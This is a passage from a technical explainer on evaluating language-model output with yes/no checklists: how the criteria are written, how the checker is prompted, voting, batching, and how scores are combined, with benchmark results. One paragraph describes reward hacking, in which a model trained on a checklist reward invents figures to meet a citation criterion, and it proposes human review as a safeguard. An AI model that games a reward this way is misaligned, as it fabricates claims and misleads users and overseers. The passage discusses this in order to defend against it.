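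A plain list also can't express how questions relate to each other or allow different ways to pass. Question 3 makes no sense if the answer to question 1 is no. An explanation that cites a thorough study without quoting a figure fails question 1, however good the study is. For this reason, *ExecRubrics* (2026) turns criteria into small programs, which can make one criterion depend on another, accept several ways of passing, and let a safety failure override everything else.

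### Who writes the questions

For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. Each criterion belongs to a particular conversation and is worth between −10 and +10 points, so the physicians could penalise dangerous advice as well as reward good advice. Physicians know which omissions matter for each patient, but they have to write new criteria for every new set of conversations.

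InFoBench, a 2024 benchmark by Qin and colleagues, needed less expertise because it took its criteria from the instructions themselves. It split 500 instructions into more than 2,000 yes/no questions. For example, an instruction to write a recommendation letter of about 250 words led to the question "Is the generated recommendation letter around 250 words?" This method misses the many requirements that people leave unstated, so a letter could meet every stated requirement and still insult the candidate.

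Also in 2024, Cook and colleagues introduced TICK, a method that prompts a language model to read an instruction and write a checklist of two to eight questions for it. This is practical to do for every new task. They also had models use the checklists to revise their own responses.

Newer methods give the model more than the instruction to base its criteria on. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), where the task is to answer questions about images, the model that writes the criteria first researches the subject on the web. It then lists what a good answer should include and links each element to a passage it found. DeCE, a method for legal answers that *Thomson* (2026) describes, derives the criteria from a correct answer to the same question. Its developers compared it with four legal experts who each had at least ten years' experience. Overall scores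 from a language model correlated with the experts' judgements at only 0.35. DeCE closed most of the gap between that and a perfect correlation, without anyone writing criteria by hand, but somebody has to supply a correct answer to every question.

For everyday instructions, models write many of the same questions as people. Furuhashi and colleagues compared 116 human-written and 158 model-written criteria for the same 50 InFoBench tasks, and more than half had an equivalent in the other set. The criteria that only people wrote were mostly about format. Those that only the model wrote often covered things the instruction didn't mention but that mattered for a good response. This comparison doesn't show whether a model could replace the physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria, which depend on specialist knowledge.

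Lee and colleagues were more cautious about relying on a model. They had people choose which aspects of quality to ask about, because a model given that task tended to misread the definitions, for example by confusing coherence with fluency.

### CheckEval step by step

CheckEval, which Lee and colleagues revised in 2025, starts from broad qualities that people already rate, such as fluency. People divide each quality into narrower parts and write a "seed" question for each part. For summaries, the parts of fluency are formatting, grammar, completeness and readability, and one seed question is "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?"

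GPT-4o expands the seed questions by writing some from a different angle ("Are all sentences complete, with no fragments or missing components?") and some that are more specific, such as whether proper nouns are spelled correctly. In a second pass, it removes questions that don't fit the quality being judged, that repeat others, or for which a "yes" wouldn't mean the text is better. For summaries, this leaves about 25 questions per quality. The checker answers them in groups, and the score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

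In one example, a chatbot's reply in a conversation about concerts got seven "yes" answers out of eight for naturalness. The only "no" was for a sentence that didn't relate directly to the topic. Human raters gave the reply full marks, while a method that asks for one score from 1 to 5 gave it a 2, with no explanation.

Expanding the list with GPT-4o's extra questions improved agreement with human ratings only slightly. The full procedure's scores correlated with those ratings at 0.48 on summaries and 0.55 on dialogue, compared with 0.46 and 0.53 without the extra questions. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the questions that people wrote.

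Lee and colleagues tested the method with 12 models on three collections of texts with human ratings: SummEval (1,600 summaries), Topical-Chat (replies in conversations) and QAGS (summaries rated only for factual consistency). They mainly compared it with G-Eval, a 2023 method in which the model reasons about a quality and then gives it a single score. The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings for five of the models.

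| Checker | SummEval, G-Eval | SummEval, CheckEval | Topical-Chat, G-Eval | Topical-Chat, CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The average gain is 0.07 or 0.08, but it varies widely between models. Models that were already good at giving overall scores improved by a few hundredths, while some that were bad at it improved far more. GPT-4o is a capable model but did poorly with G-Eval, so models that are bad at giving overall scores aren't always weak in general. Mistral Small got worse on Topical-Chat. On QAGS, CheckEval beat G-Eval with 9 of the 12 models.

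Lee and colleagues also had people answer the checklists. For 20 summaries, the people's checklist scores correlated at 0.69 with the original human ratings, and three large models' scores correlated with the people's checklist scores at 0.72 or 0.73. So even when people answer the questions, the result differs noticeably from an overall rating. Some of that difference must come from the questions themselves or from noise in the original ratings, and a better checker would not remove it.

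### What the gain of 0.45 measures

*CheckEval* is best known for raising "average agreement across evaluator models" by 0.45. That is agreement among the models, not agreement with people.

Lee and colleagues treated the models as raters and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They calculated alpha for six groups: all 12 models; the large, medium and small open models separately; the GPT models; and the three models that agreed best with people. With two collections of texts, this gives 12 comparisons between CheckEval and G-Eval. Alpha is higher with CheckEval in all 12, by between 0.13 (small models on Topical-Chat) and 0.66 (large models on Topical-Chat), and the mean gain is 0.45.

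The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Lee and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, which shows a mean gain of only 0.23, and 0.10 on Topical-Chat alone. Alpha and kappa have the same values for CheckEval but very different ones for G-Eval. For the large models on Topical-Chat, G-Eval has an alpha of 0.01 and a kappa of 0.51.

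CheckEval's alpha and kappa probably measure agreement on individual answers, since the two are identical to two decimals almost everywhere, as one would expect for yes/no data. Two models can more easily agree that all the words are spelled correctly than that a text deserves a 3 for fluency. In a separate test by Lee and colleagues, the answer format alone did not account for the improvement, so narrower questions seem to help too.

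Even with the checklist, the small models agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.24 on SummEval and 0.17 on Topical-Chat. The large models reached 0.67 on both, close to the agreement among the human raters of SummEval (a kappa of about 0.7). On yes/no questions about relevance, though, three people agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.53. Adding three large models as raters lowered the kappa only slightly, to 0.49, so by that measure the models behaved much like additional people.

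### BinEval

BinEval, the method in Cho, Chawla and colleagues' *Ask, Don't Judge* (2026), drops the human-written seed questions and starts from the prompt that describes the task, for example "Summarise this article in three sentences". A language model then writes the questions, following a second prompt that is the same for every task. According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a detailed summary of the method, the model first lists the requirements in the task prompt, then turns each one into yes/no questions, which it groups by the quality they check, such as coherence or fluency.

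The checker answers every question separately. The score for one quality is the share of its questions that get a "yes", and the overall score is the share across all N questions:

S = (number of "yes" answers) / N

To compare the share of "yes" answers, S, with human ratings on a scale from a to b, convert it using S × (b − a) + a. For example, a text with 15 "yes" answers out of 20 has a share of 0.75, which becomes 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

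Cho and colleagues tested BinEval on the same three collections as CheckEval. The baselines included G-Eval and UniEval, an older method that asks a model one yes/no question per quality. With Claude as the checker, BinEval's rank correlation with the human ratings on SummEval averaged 0.563, the highest of the methods compared. It also had the highest average on Topical-Chat and narrowly beat G-Eval on QAGS.

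In these comparisons, BinEval ran on Claude and G-Eval ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023, so some of BinEval's lead may come from the newer model. But BinEval also beat G-Eval and UniEval when it ran on gpt-oss, a weaker open model. UniEval's fluency scores had almost no correlation with the human ratings in that comparison, which suggests that one yes/no question per quality is too few. Nearly every text passes if the only question is "Is this text fluent?"

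The exception was relevance, where G-Eval was better. NotesByLex suggests that concrete qualities split into questions more easily than broad ones, which seems right. An evaluator can check a summary's factual consistency one statement at a time, but judging whether it picked out what matters in the article requires considering everything it includes and leaves out.

BinEval can also improve the prompts by finding questions on which the checker and the human ratings disagree, then having a model rewrite the instructions. When gpt-oss revised its own prompt this way, its correlation for fluency rose by 0.119. When Claude Sonnet 4 served as the reference instead of people, the correlation for consistency rose by 0.136. Relevance didn't improve in either case.

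Many small questions should work better than one large one because a single mistake has less effect on the result. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026), which builds on CheckEval, describes the extra questions as an "error buffer". If the checker misinterprets one question about grammar, it will probably still interpret the others correctly, and the share of "yes" answers will change only a little. This works only when the errors are unrelated, because a checker with no knowledge of the subject will get all the related questions wrong.

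### Studies that found little or no gain

Furuhashi and colleagues asked whether checklists are needed at all. They used six methods to generate checklists with GPT-4o and gave them to eight checkers. The checkers chose the better response in each of 885 pairs with human judgements, and gave a score from 1 to 5 to each of 250 responses to InFoBench tasks.

They also tried using checklists selectively. Each checker first judged a case ten times without a checklist, and was given one only if those judgements disagreed too much. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of checker and checklist method when the checker chose between two responses, but in none of the 48 when it gave scores from 1 to 5. No way of writing checklists was consistently best, and making them half as long or one and a half times as long did not consistently help.

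Six of the eight checkers still did worst without a checklist when choosing between two responses, so the study doesn't show that checklists are useless. It also used checklists differently from CheckEval, where the score comes directly from the answers. In the study, the checkers answered the questions and then gave an overall judgement, which they could base on anything.

Furuhashi and colleagues then removed criteria one at a time to see how each affected the agreement between a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and the human ratings. In the checklists that had made agreement worse, about 40% of the criteria were individually harmful, though usually only slightly. Most of these harmful criteria looked reasonable, and many matched criteria that people had written for the same task. Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that the human ratings are at fault. Different experts' ratings of the InFoBench responses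 correlated at only 0.35 on the easy tasks and 0.52 on the hard ones.

The least favourable results come from the research organisation RAND. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of having a language model grade open-ended answers:

- one request with the full grading instructions, returning one grade ("single rubric")
- the same, after a language model has rewritten the instructions
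- a separate yes/no request for each item that the answer should contain ("list of items")
- a set of weighted criteria and sub-criteria, which a language model derives from the instructions ("criteria decomposition")
- automatic optimisation of the prompt with a tool called DSPy

Two of the four datasets allow a comparison between the single grade and the yes/no questions. BioTAQ contains 48 answers to biology questions, and TwistDNA contains records of AI agents trying to order DNA sequences. Each method's error is its average distance from the experts' grade, as a percentage of the grading scale, so lower numbers are better.

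| Checker | BioTAQ, one grade | BioTAQ, yes/no | TwistDNA, one grade | TwistDNA, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

On BioTAQ, separate questions improved results with the three smaller models and slightly worsened them with the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues think small models have trouble applying many requirements at once, while larger ones do not. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, but the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku is large. On TwistDNA, the yes/no questions were worse with every model.

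The single grade in this study is based on detailed criteria, unlike the vague 1-to-5 score that CheckEval was compared with. BioTAQ's grading instructions list what each answer should contain, with up to 22 items per question, and the checker receives the whole list in one request. The comparison on BioTAQ is therefore between two ways of using the same criteria, and it doesn't show that a checker could do without them.

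Criteria decomposition did worse than the single grade in all ten tests, which covered five models on student essays and on attempts to make chatbots produce harmful content. The smallest increase in error was from 13.4 to 13.6, for GPT-4.1 on the essays, and the largest was from 13.3 to 38.7, for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the harmful content. But this method has a weakness that yes/no questions don't share, because an algorithm set the weights of the sub-criteria by fitting them to 85 artificial examples. Dev and colleagues believe the weights fitted those examples too closely to work on real texts.

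*SESSE* (2026) found that splitting a judgement into narrow questions made little difference to accuracy for capable checkers. The method compares two responses by having the checker decide, on each of many narrow points, whether A is better, B is better or the point doesn't apply. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of asking the same checker to reason and pick a winner, but it took about 282 requests per pair. SESSE did worse on reasoning and code. The paper's explanation is that narrow questions can't replace running the program or following a derivation to the end. For example, a program may fail to compile even if it has sensible variable names, handles the edge cases and uses the right algorithm.

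These results suggest that splitting a judgement into yes/no questions helps most when the quality being judged consists of separate parts, and when the checker is weak or the alternative is a vague score. Splitting helps less with a strong model that has detailed grading instructions. Most of the checkers in these studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and today's models are much stronger, so splitting probably improves accuracy less now than it did in the CheckEval table. The record of which questions a text failed is still useful with any model.

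### Faults that no question covers

A checklist cannot penalise a fault that nobody wrote a question about. Suppose someone adds the false claim "The bridge also ended all road deaths in the town" to the bridge explanation. The explanation is now worse, but it still scores 3 out of 4. A checker that gives one overall score could lower the score because of the false claim.

Writing more questions has limited benefit because new questions tend to resemble the old ones. People who reviewed CheckEval's filtered checklists still wanted to delete one or two questions per quality, mostly because those questions overlapped with others. A general question such as "Is every statement in the explanation true?" would cover the invented sentence, but it would bring back the original difficulty, since the checker would have to find and verify every statement to give a single verdict.

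*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do financial research, adds criteria after reading the response. The basic checklist comes from the question alone. It covers task completion, reasoning, evidence and scope, and includes some criteria for faults. A checker then compares each claim in the response with the record of what the agent found, and looks for further evidence where that record is insufficient. Each false claim becomes a new criterion that the response has failed. Each error counts only once, and a critical error caps the total score. The response would therefore lose points for the invented sentence about road deaths, even though nobody had anticipated it.

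That catches false statements but not omissions. *Cross-Examination Framework* (Raha, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) addresses both for texts that have a source, such as translations, summaries and clinical notes. It generates questions from both the source and the new text, then uses each text to answer the questions from the other. If the source of a clinical note mentions a penicillin allergy, the questions will include "Is the patient allergic to penicillin?", which can't be answered from a note that leaves the allergy out. Questions from the note catch claims that the source doesn't support, such as an unfounded diagnosis. No one has to foresee the particular fault. But the method needs a source that contains everything relevant, and a chatbot's answer to an open question doesn't have one.

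*SESSE* takes its questions from mistakes the checker has already made on practice cases. The questions therefore target real weaknesses, but the work has to start again whenever the checker or the subject changes.

Gaps in a checklist's coverage do the most harm when the checklist is used as a training reward. If no criterion mentions a fault, the model loses no reward for it, and the fault may become more common if it makes other criteria easier to meet. For example, if one criterion rewards citing a figure and none checks its source, the model can earn reward by inventing figures. One safeguard that adds little work is to collect an overall score as well, and have a person read the texts that do well on the checklist but badly overall. Any fault the reader finds can become a new question.

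## Putting the questions to the model

A checker can give different verdicts on the same text and criteria, depending on the prompt. Whoever writes the prompt decides what the checker reads, what it counts as a "no", whether it reasons before answering, and how many criteria it handles at once. The effect of these decisions on the results ranges from a point or two to more than twenty points.

### A complete prompt

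Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *iLLuMinaTE*, describe a system that explains to students in online courses why a model expects them to pass or fail. It can construct its explanations in eight ways, and GPT-4o checked the results with yes/no questions. In paraphrase, the checker's prompt is:

- Read the input, if there is any, and the generated text. Answer each question with YES or NO.
- Answer YES only if the text completely fulfils the condition. Even a small inaccuracy rules out a YES. If the question is whether every sentence is in the second person, one sentence that isn't makes the answer NO.
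- Answer NO if the text fails the condition or contains nothing that could answer the question. If the question is whether the second sentence is a compound sentence, and the text has only one sentence, the answer is NO.
- Here are the questions.
- Return a list of answers separated by commas.

This takes little compute because one request covers all the questions and the reply is only a few words long. But the checker must answer each question yes or no, and it has no room to write out its reasoning.

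### What the checker reads

The prompt has to give the checker everything the criteria refer to. For example, one question in *iLLuMinaTE* is whether the explanation uses the model's prediction correctly, so the checker needs that prediction.

Some information is better left out of the prompt. In their main tests, Rao and Callison-Burch removed HealthBench's physician-written ideal answers from the checkers' input. A checker that sees an ideal answer may compare the response with that answer instead of with the criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch also hid the points attached to each possible verdict. Other prompts show the points, but hiding them seems safer, since the points for a criterion don't affect whether a text meets it.

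Worked examples can help a little. In a test of *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash give 819 verdicts on students' chemistry answers. Adding five graded answers to the prompt raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 wrong verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. The framework balances "met" and "unmet" verdicts among the examples so that the checker doesn't learn to expect one more than the other.

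### What counts as "no"

Suppose the bridge explanation says the council counted cars for a month, when the count lasted five weeks. The explanation gets three other details right and doesn't mention how the council counted. A checklist has one question about each of these five points, and the score depends on the rule for when to answer "no".

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Small inaccuracies and missing information both count as "no" (*iLLuMinaTE*) | 3 of 5, 60% |
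| Only missing information counts as "no" | 4 of 5, 80% |
| Small inaccuracies pass, and questions about missing information drop out | 4 of 4, 100% |

None of these rules is wrong, but scores produced under different rules aren't comparable.

A strict rule also makes the exact wording of a criterion more important. For seven of the eight types of explanation in *iLLuMinaTE*, one question asked whether the analysis was based "largely" on the results the system had received, and at least 92% of the explanations passed. For the eighth type, the question used "only" instead, and between 45% and 65% passed. When even a small inaccuracy means "no", one outside remark is enough to fail "only". The change of word probably accounts for much of the gap, since a closely related type, checked with "largely", passed at least 98% of the time, although the explanations of the eighth type may also have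 been worse.

GPT-4o and the human experts also agreed least on the eighth type, at 82% compared with 95% overall, because GPT-4o was much stricter. Swamy and colleagues accepted this because GPT-4o erred towards harshness. That is reasonable for a cautious overall figure, but a checker that is harsher on one type distorts comparisons between the eight.

A third answer, "cannot assess", separates missing evidence from failure. In the prompts used by Rao and Callison-Burch, "met" means the thing described in the criterion is present, "unmet" means it is absent, and "cannot assess" means there is not enough evidence to decide. They tell the checker to use the third answer rarely, since it could otherwise avoid every hard case. *Autorubric* offers four ways to score this answer, including skipping the criterion and giving partial credit.

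### Strict and flexible wording

RuVerBench, the test set by Peng and colleagues, compares checkers' verdicts with human verdicts on long research reports and on step-by-step records of coding agents' work. The paper's experiments with prompts, batching and voting all use the same six models and the same 20% of the cases.

The default prompt for coding records tells the checker to answer "success" if the agent clearly followed a requirement and "fail" if the agent clearly violated the requirement or ignored it when it applied. The prompt doesn't cover cases where the evidence is unclear. The human annotators' rule for such cases was to mark a requirement as unmet unless there was positive evidence that the agent had met it.

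The strict version adds a similar rule that the answer is "fail" if fulfilment is implicit, ambiguous or partial, or if a key detail is missing. The flexible version instead has a rule to accept different wording or order if the meaning is the same. The table shows how each version changed balanced accuracy, in percentage points. The models are listed from best to worst by their coding scores on the full benchmark.

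| Model | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Coding, flexible | Coding, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. Strict wording did help the two weakest models most on coding, but the strongest, Kimi K2.6, lost 9.2 points. The direction of the change is more consistent, as strict wording hurt the top three models on coding and helped the bottom three. A strict instruction presumably makes any checker answer "no" more often, which helps a checker that accepts too much but harms one that is already demanding enough.

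The smaller changes could easily be due to chance. Only 145 of the 843 coding criteria in the full benchmark are unmet, so a fifth of the criteria would include about 29 unmet ones, spread over four equally weighted categories. A single different verdict on an unmet criterion can change the total by almost two points, and even the gain of 11.8 could come from seven such verdicts.

### Reasoning first, and one criterion at a time

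RubricEval, by Pan and colleagues, tests whether checkers can tell if a chatbot's response meets a single requirement of its instructions. One experiment varies whether the checker explains its reasoning before the verdict and whether it receives one criterion per request or the whole checklist. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, no reasoning | 61.0 | 63.4 |
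| Whole checklist, reasoning first | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One criterion, no reasoning | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One criterion, reasoning first | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Each change helps, and together they add 16 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 19 for GPT-4.1. The *iLLuMinaTE* prompt uses the combination in the first row. The two changes also brought different checkers' scores closer together. When three models graded the same responses, their scores ranged from 55% to 80% with whole checklists and no reasoning, and from 62% to 74% with single criteria and reasoning.

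The gains in accuracy are probably overstated because of how Pan and colleagues chose and labelled the cases. They kept only criteria on which four models, including GPT-4.1, had disagreed when judging whole checklists. The four models then judged these criteria again and gave reasons. If they agreed, their verdict became the reference label and the case went into the easy set. GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% on that set when it judged one criterion at a time and used reasoning, but this score largely reflects agreement with its own earlier answers. Those two changes together raised its score by 27 points on the easy set and by 13 on the hard set, where two other models settled the labels.

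Written reasoning can influence a verdict only if it comes first, because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end. The prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* therefore requires a critique before the verdict. RuVerBench's prompt for research reports asks for "yes" or "no" first and then a justification. The order matters less there, because the six models reason internally before they answer. Neither model in the RubricEval experiment does that by default, so newer models probably gain less from an instruction to reason. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the evidence on reasoning as mixed and make reasoning an optional setting in *Autorubric*.

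### Several criteria in one request

If each criterion has its own request, the text has to be sent again each time. Coding records in RuVerBench average 49,400 tokens (words or parts of words), so checking five criteria takes about 247,000 tokens of input in separate requests and about 50,000 in a single request. Providers can reduce the extra processing by storing their work on the repeated text and reusing it. *Autorubric* uses this feature.

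*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses three formats: one criterion per request, all criteria in one request with a verdict for each, and all criteria in one request with only a count of those met, such as 2/3. The count is the shortest reply, but it doesn't show which criterion failed.

RuVerBench is a better test of batching than RubricEval because people supplied its labels. On research reports, putting two to four criteria in a request changed balanced accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points, and one model, Qwen3.5-27B, improved slightly at every batch size. On coding records, every model lost accuracy with four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with only two criteria, and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 with five. GLM-5.1 scores about 81% on the full coding set when given one criterion at a time, so a loss that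 large would leave it no better than guessing.

Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of evidence. The coding records are about seven times as long as the reports, and the evidence for one criterion may be scattered over many commands, failures and repairs. But the effect of each batch size is uncertain. GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with three criteria and lost 15.4 with four, which suggests that each figure is based on few cases.

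Criteria in the same request can also affect one another's verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares verdicts on medical conversations when up to ten criteria per conversation are judged separately and together. Qwen3-32B changed 11% of its verdicts when the criteria shared a request, and only 36% of the conversations kept all their verdicts. Randomness can't explain this, since repeating the same request gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time. On scientific questions, shuffling the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts.

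The verdicts that changed when models judged criteria together weren't clearly worse. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1, the reference, on 83.0% of criteria when it judged them separately and 81.5% when it judged them together. Two smaller models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they judged the criteria together. GPT-4.1 makes mistakes too, so agreement with it is an imperfect measure of accuracy, but related criteria may sometimes provide useful context for each other. Training Qwen3-8B to give the same verdicts in both formats made it more consistent but slightly reduced its agreement with GPT-4.1.

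Batched answers also need labels. *iLLuMinaTE* asks for an unlabelled list of answers, so if the model skips a question, every later answer is matched to the wrong question. RuVerBench's batch prompts require the model to repeat each criterion's identifier beside its verdict.

For short texts and reports, then, a small batch may be worth the saving. For long agent records, separate requests are much safer.

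### Asking several times

A language model can answer "yes" to a question once and "no" the next time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. With majority voting, the model answers the same question several times, and the more common answer is taken as the result.

In RuVerBench, most of the gain from voting came within the first three to five votes. On coding records, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 3.3 points with three votes, 4.3 with five and 4.0 with nine, while Seed 2.0 Pro never gained more than 0.6. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. On research reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points.

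To see why voting can make a checker worse, let p be the probability that a single answer on a particular criterion is right. The probability that the majority of three answers is right is

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term covers three right answers, and the second covers exactly two. For any odd number of votes k, the formula is the sum of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j) over every majority size j, from (k + 1)/2 to k. C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of k.

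| Chance that one answer is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |

If the checker is usually right about a criterion and occasionally slips, voting removes the slips. If it usually misunderstands the criterion, voting removes the occasions when it happened to be right. Peng and colleagues found both effects in GPT-OSS-120B. On the 80% of coding criteria that it usually got right, seven votes brought it to 99.6%. On the other 20%, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. (The zero is true by definition, because the same nine answers determined which criteria it "usually" got wrong.)

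Rao and Callison-Burch found equally uneven effects on 80 synthetic chatbot conversations, judged mostly on graded criteria. Having the same model judge three or five times raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's by 2.0 to 4.1. Llama 3.1 8B gained up to 5.4 points, but its kappa stayed near zero. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

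### Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no"

The share of "yes" votes shows how likely a checker is to answer "yes". Sometimes a single request is enough to measure this, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software with access to those probabilities can read them at the position where the verdict should appear. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

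A score like this allows a cutoff other than 0.5. A safety monitor could treat everything below 0.9 as a failure, which would catch more unmet criteria but raise more false alarms. The fact-checking system QA-NatVer uses such probabilities to choose between relations.

This method is hard to combine with reasoning. Once a model has written out its reasons, they usually support one verdict, and the probability of that verdict is close to 1 even if the reasoning was shaky. Averaging over several rounds of reasoning would help, but would cost as much as voting. Some providers also don't reveal the probabilities. The language models that Rao and Callison-Burch compared with cheaper "decision models" returned only a verdict and an explanation. Even when a score is available, only a comparison with labelled cases can show how often the checker is right at that score, and for a score of 0.75 it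 may not be 75% of the time.

### Having the model write code

Some criteria can be computed, such as whether a letter has between 225 and 275 words, or whether traffic fell on most days in a table of daily counts. For these, the model can write a short program that does the counting and gives the verdict. The program will give the same verdict every time it runs on the same data, but if the model misunderstood the criterion, the program will repeat that mistake on every run.

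In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested such programs against human labels. Four open models wrote statements about small tables, such as "Most arthritis patients are non-smokers", and then a Python function to check each one. The models were given only the column headings when writing the functions, so they couldn't tailor the code to particular values. People labelled 600 statements per model as true or false. Overall, the programs' results matched the human labels 91.2% of the time. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

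| Model | Agreement | True statements wrongly rejected | False statements caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 90 of 338 | 230 of 262 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.7% | 46 of 452 | 144 of 148 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.0% | 22 of 554 | 44 of 46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.5% | 14 of 579 | 20 of 21 |

GPT-OSS-120B's high agreement is less informative than the fact that its code identified 20 of 21 false statements, because 96.5% of its statements were true. Each model checked its own statements, so the four rows aren't a comparison of the models on equal tasks.

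Of the 211 disagreements, 172 were true statements that the code rejected. Many of the errors came from misreading a logical word, especially in Llama 3.1 8B's code. One function rejected "Most employees have a performance rating of 4.0 or higher" because a single employee had a 3.8, as if "most" meant "all". Another was meant to check that every player was a guard, centre or forward, and it listed all 15 as violations although each had one of those positions. In at least eight cases, the code reported no violations and still returned "false".

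A person can easily spot such contradictions because the code shows every step behind the verdict. A second program could also flag every "false" that comes with zero violations. In more obvious failures, between 5 and 14 of every 100 tables dropped out at the checking stage, depending on the model. A pipeline that relies on generated code therefore needs a fallback, such as asking the checker the question in words.

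## Combining the answers into one judgement

The rule for combining the checker's verdicts determines how much harm a wrong verdict does. One false "no" can make a sound text fail under one rule but lower its score by only a few points under another.

### Four rules

In these formulas, v_i is 1 if the checker answers "yes" to criterion i and 0 if it answers "no". N is the number of criteria, and w_i is the weight of criterion i.

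| Rule | Formula | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | v_1 × v_2 × … × v_N | decisions where one fault spoils the whole text, such as accepting a factual claim |
| Share passed | (v_1 + … + v_N) / N | comparing systems over many texts |
| Weighted sum | (w_1 v_1 + … + w_N v_N) / (w_1 + … + w_N) | texts whose requirements differ in importance, such as medical advice |
| Fitted model | f(v_1, …, v_N), with f learned from human ratings | predicting a human rating when rated examples exist |

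The bridge explanation met three of its four criteria and failed the one about covering the whole old town. It fails if every criterion must be met, and scores 75% if the score is the share of criteria met. If that share is weighted, with weight 3 for the failed criterion and 1 for each of the others, it scores 50%.

Many weights come from labels. The prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and give it a weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives faults negative weights and awards the points to responses that avoid them. Suppose two good properties have weights 3 and 2, and a dangerous recommendation has weight −5. A response with both properties earns 10 of 10 points if it avoids the recommendation and 5 otherwise. Under the stricter rule in *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed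 pitfall cancels the credit earned elsewhere.

The exact weights often matter little. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and tried four ways of weighting the criteria to pick the better of two responses. Accuracy stayed between 71.3% and 73.3% across two checkers. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), reweighting the parts of the score changed the three agents' averages by less than 1.5 points and did not change their ranking.

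However, equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its "gain", the difference between its average score when met and when unmet. For yes/no verdicts, the gain is TPR + TNR − 1, which is Youden's J again. If two equally weighted criteria both have a TPR of 0.95, but one has a TNR of 0.95 and the other 0.25, their gains are 0.90 and 0.20, so the first has 4.5 times as much influence.

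Correcting this imbalance can make the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to give every criterion the same gain, the share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order fell in five of six comparisons. One reason is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise. The form of the scores mattered far more. On one dataset, a continuous measure of how strongly the checker favoured "yes" put 75% of the groups in the right order, compared with 31% for plain yes/no verdicts, probably because yes/no totals often tie.

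### A logical rule over phrases

*LOREN* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes an older fact-checking system that applies a three-valued version of the all-must-pass rule. The system labels each phrase of a claim as supported, refuted or unknown. The claim is refuted if any phrase is refuted, and supported if every phrase is supported. Otherwise the verdict is "not enough information".

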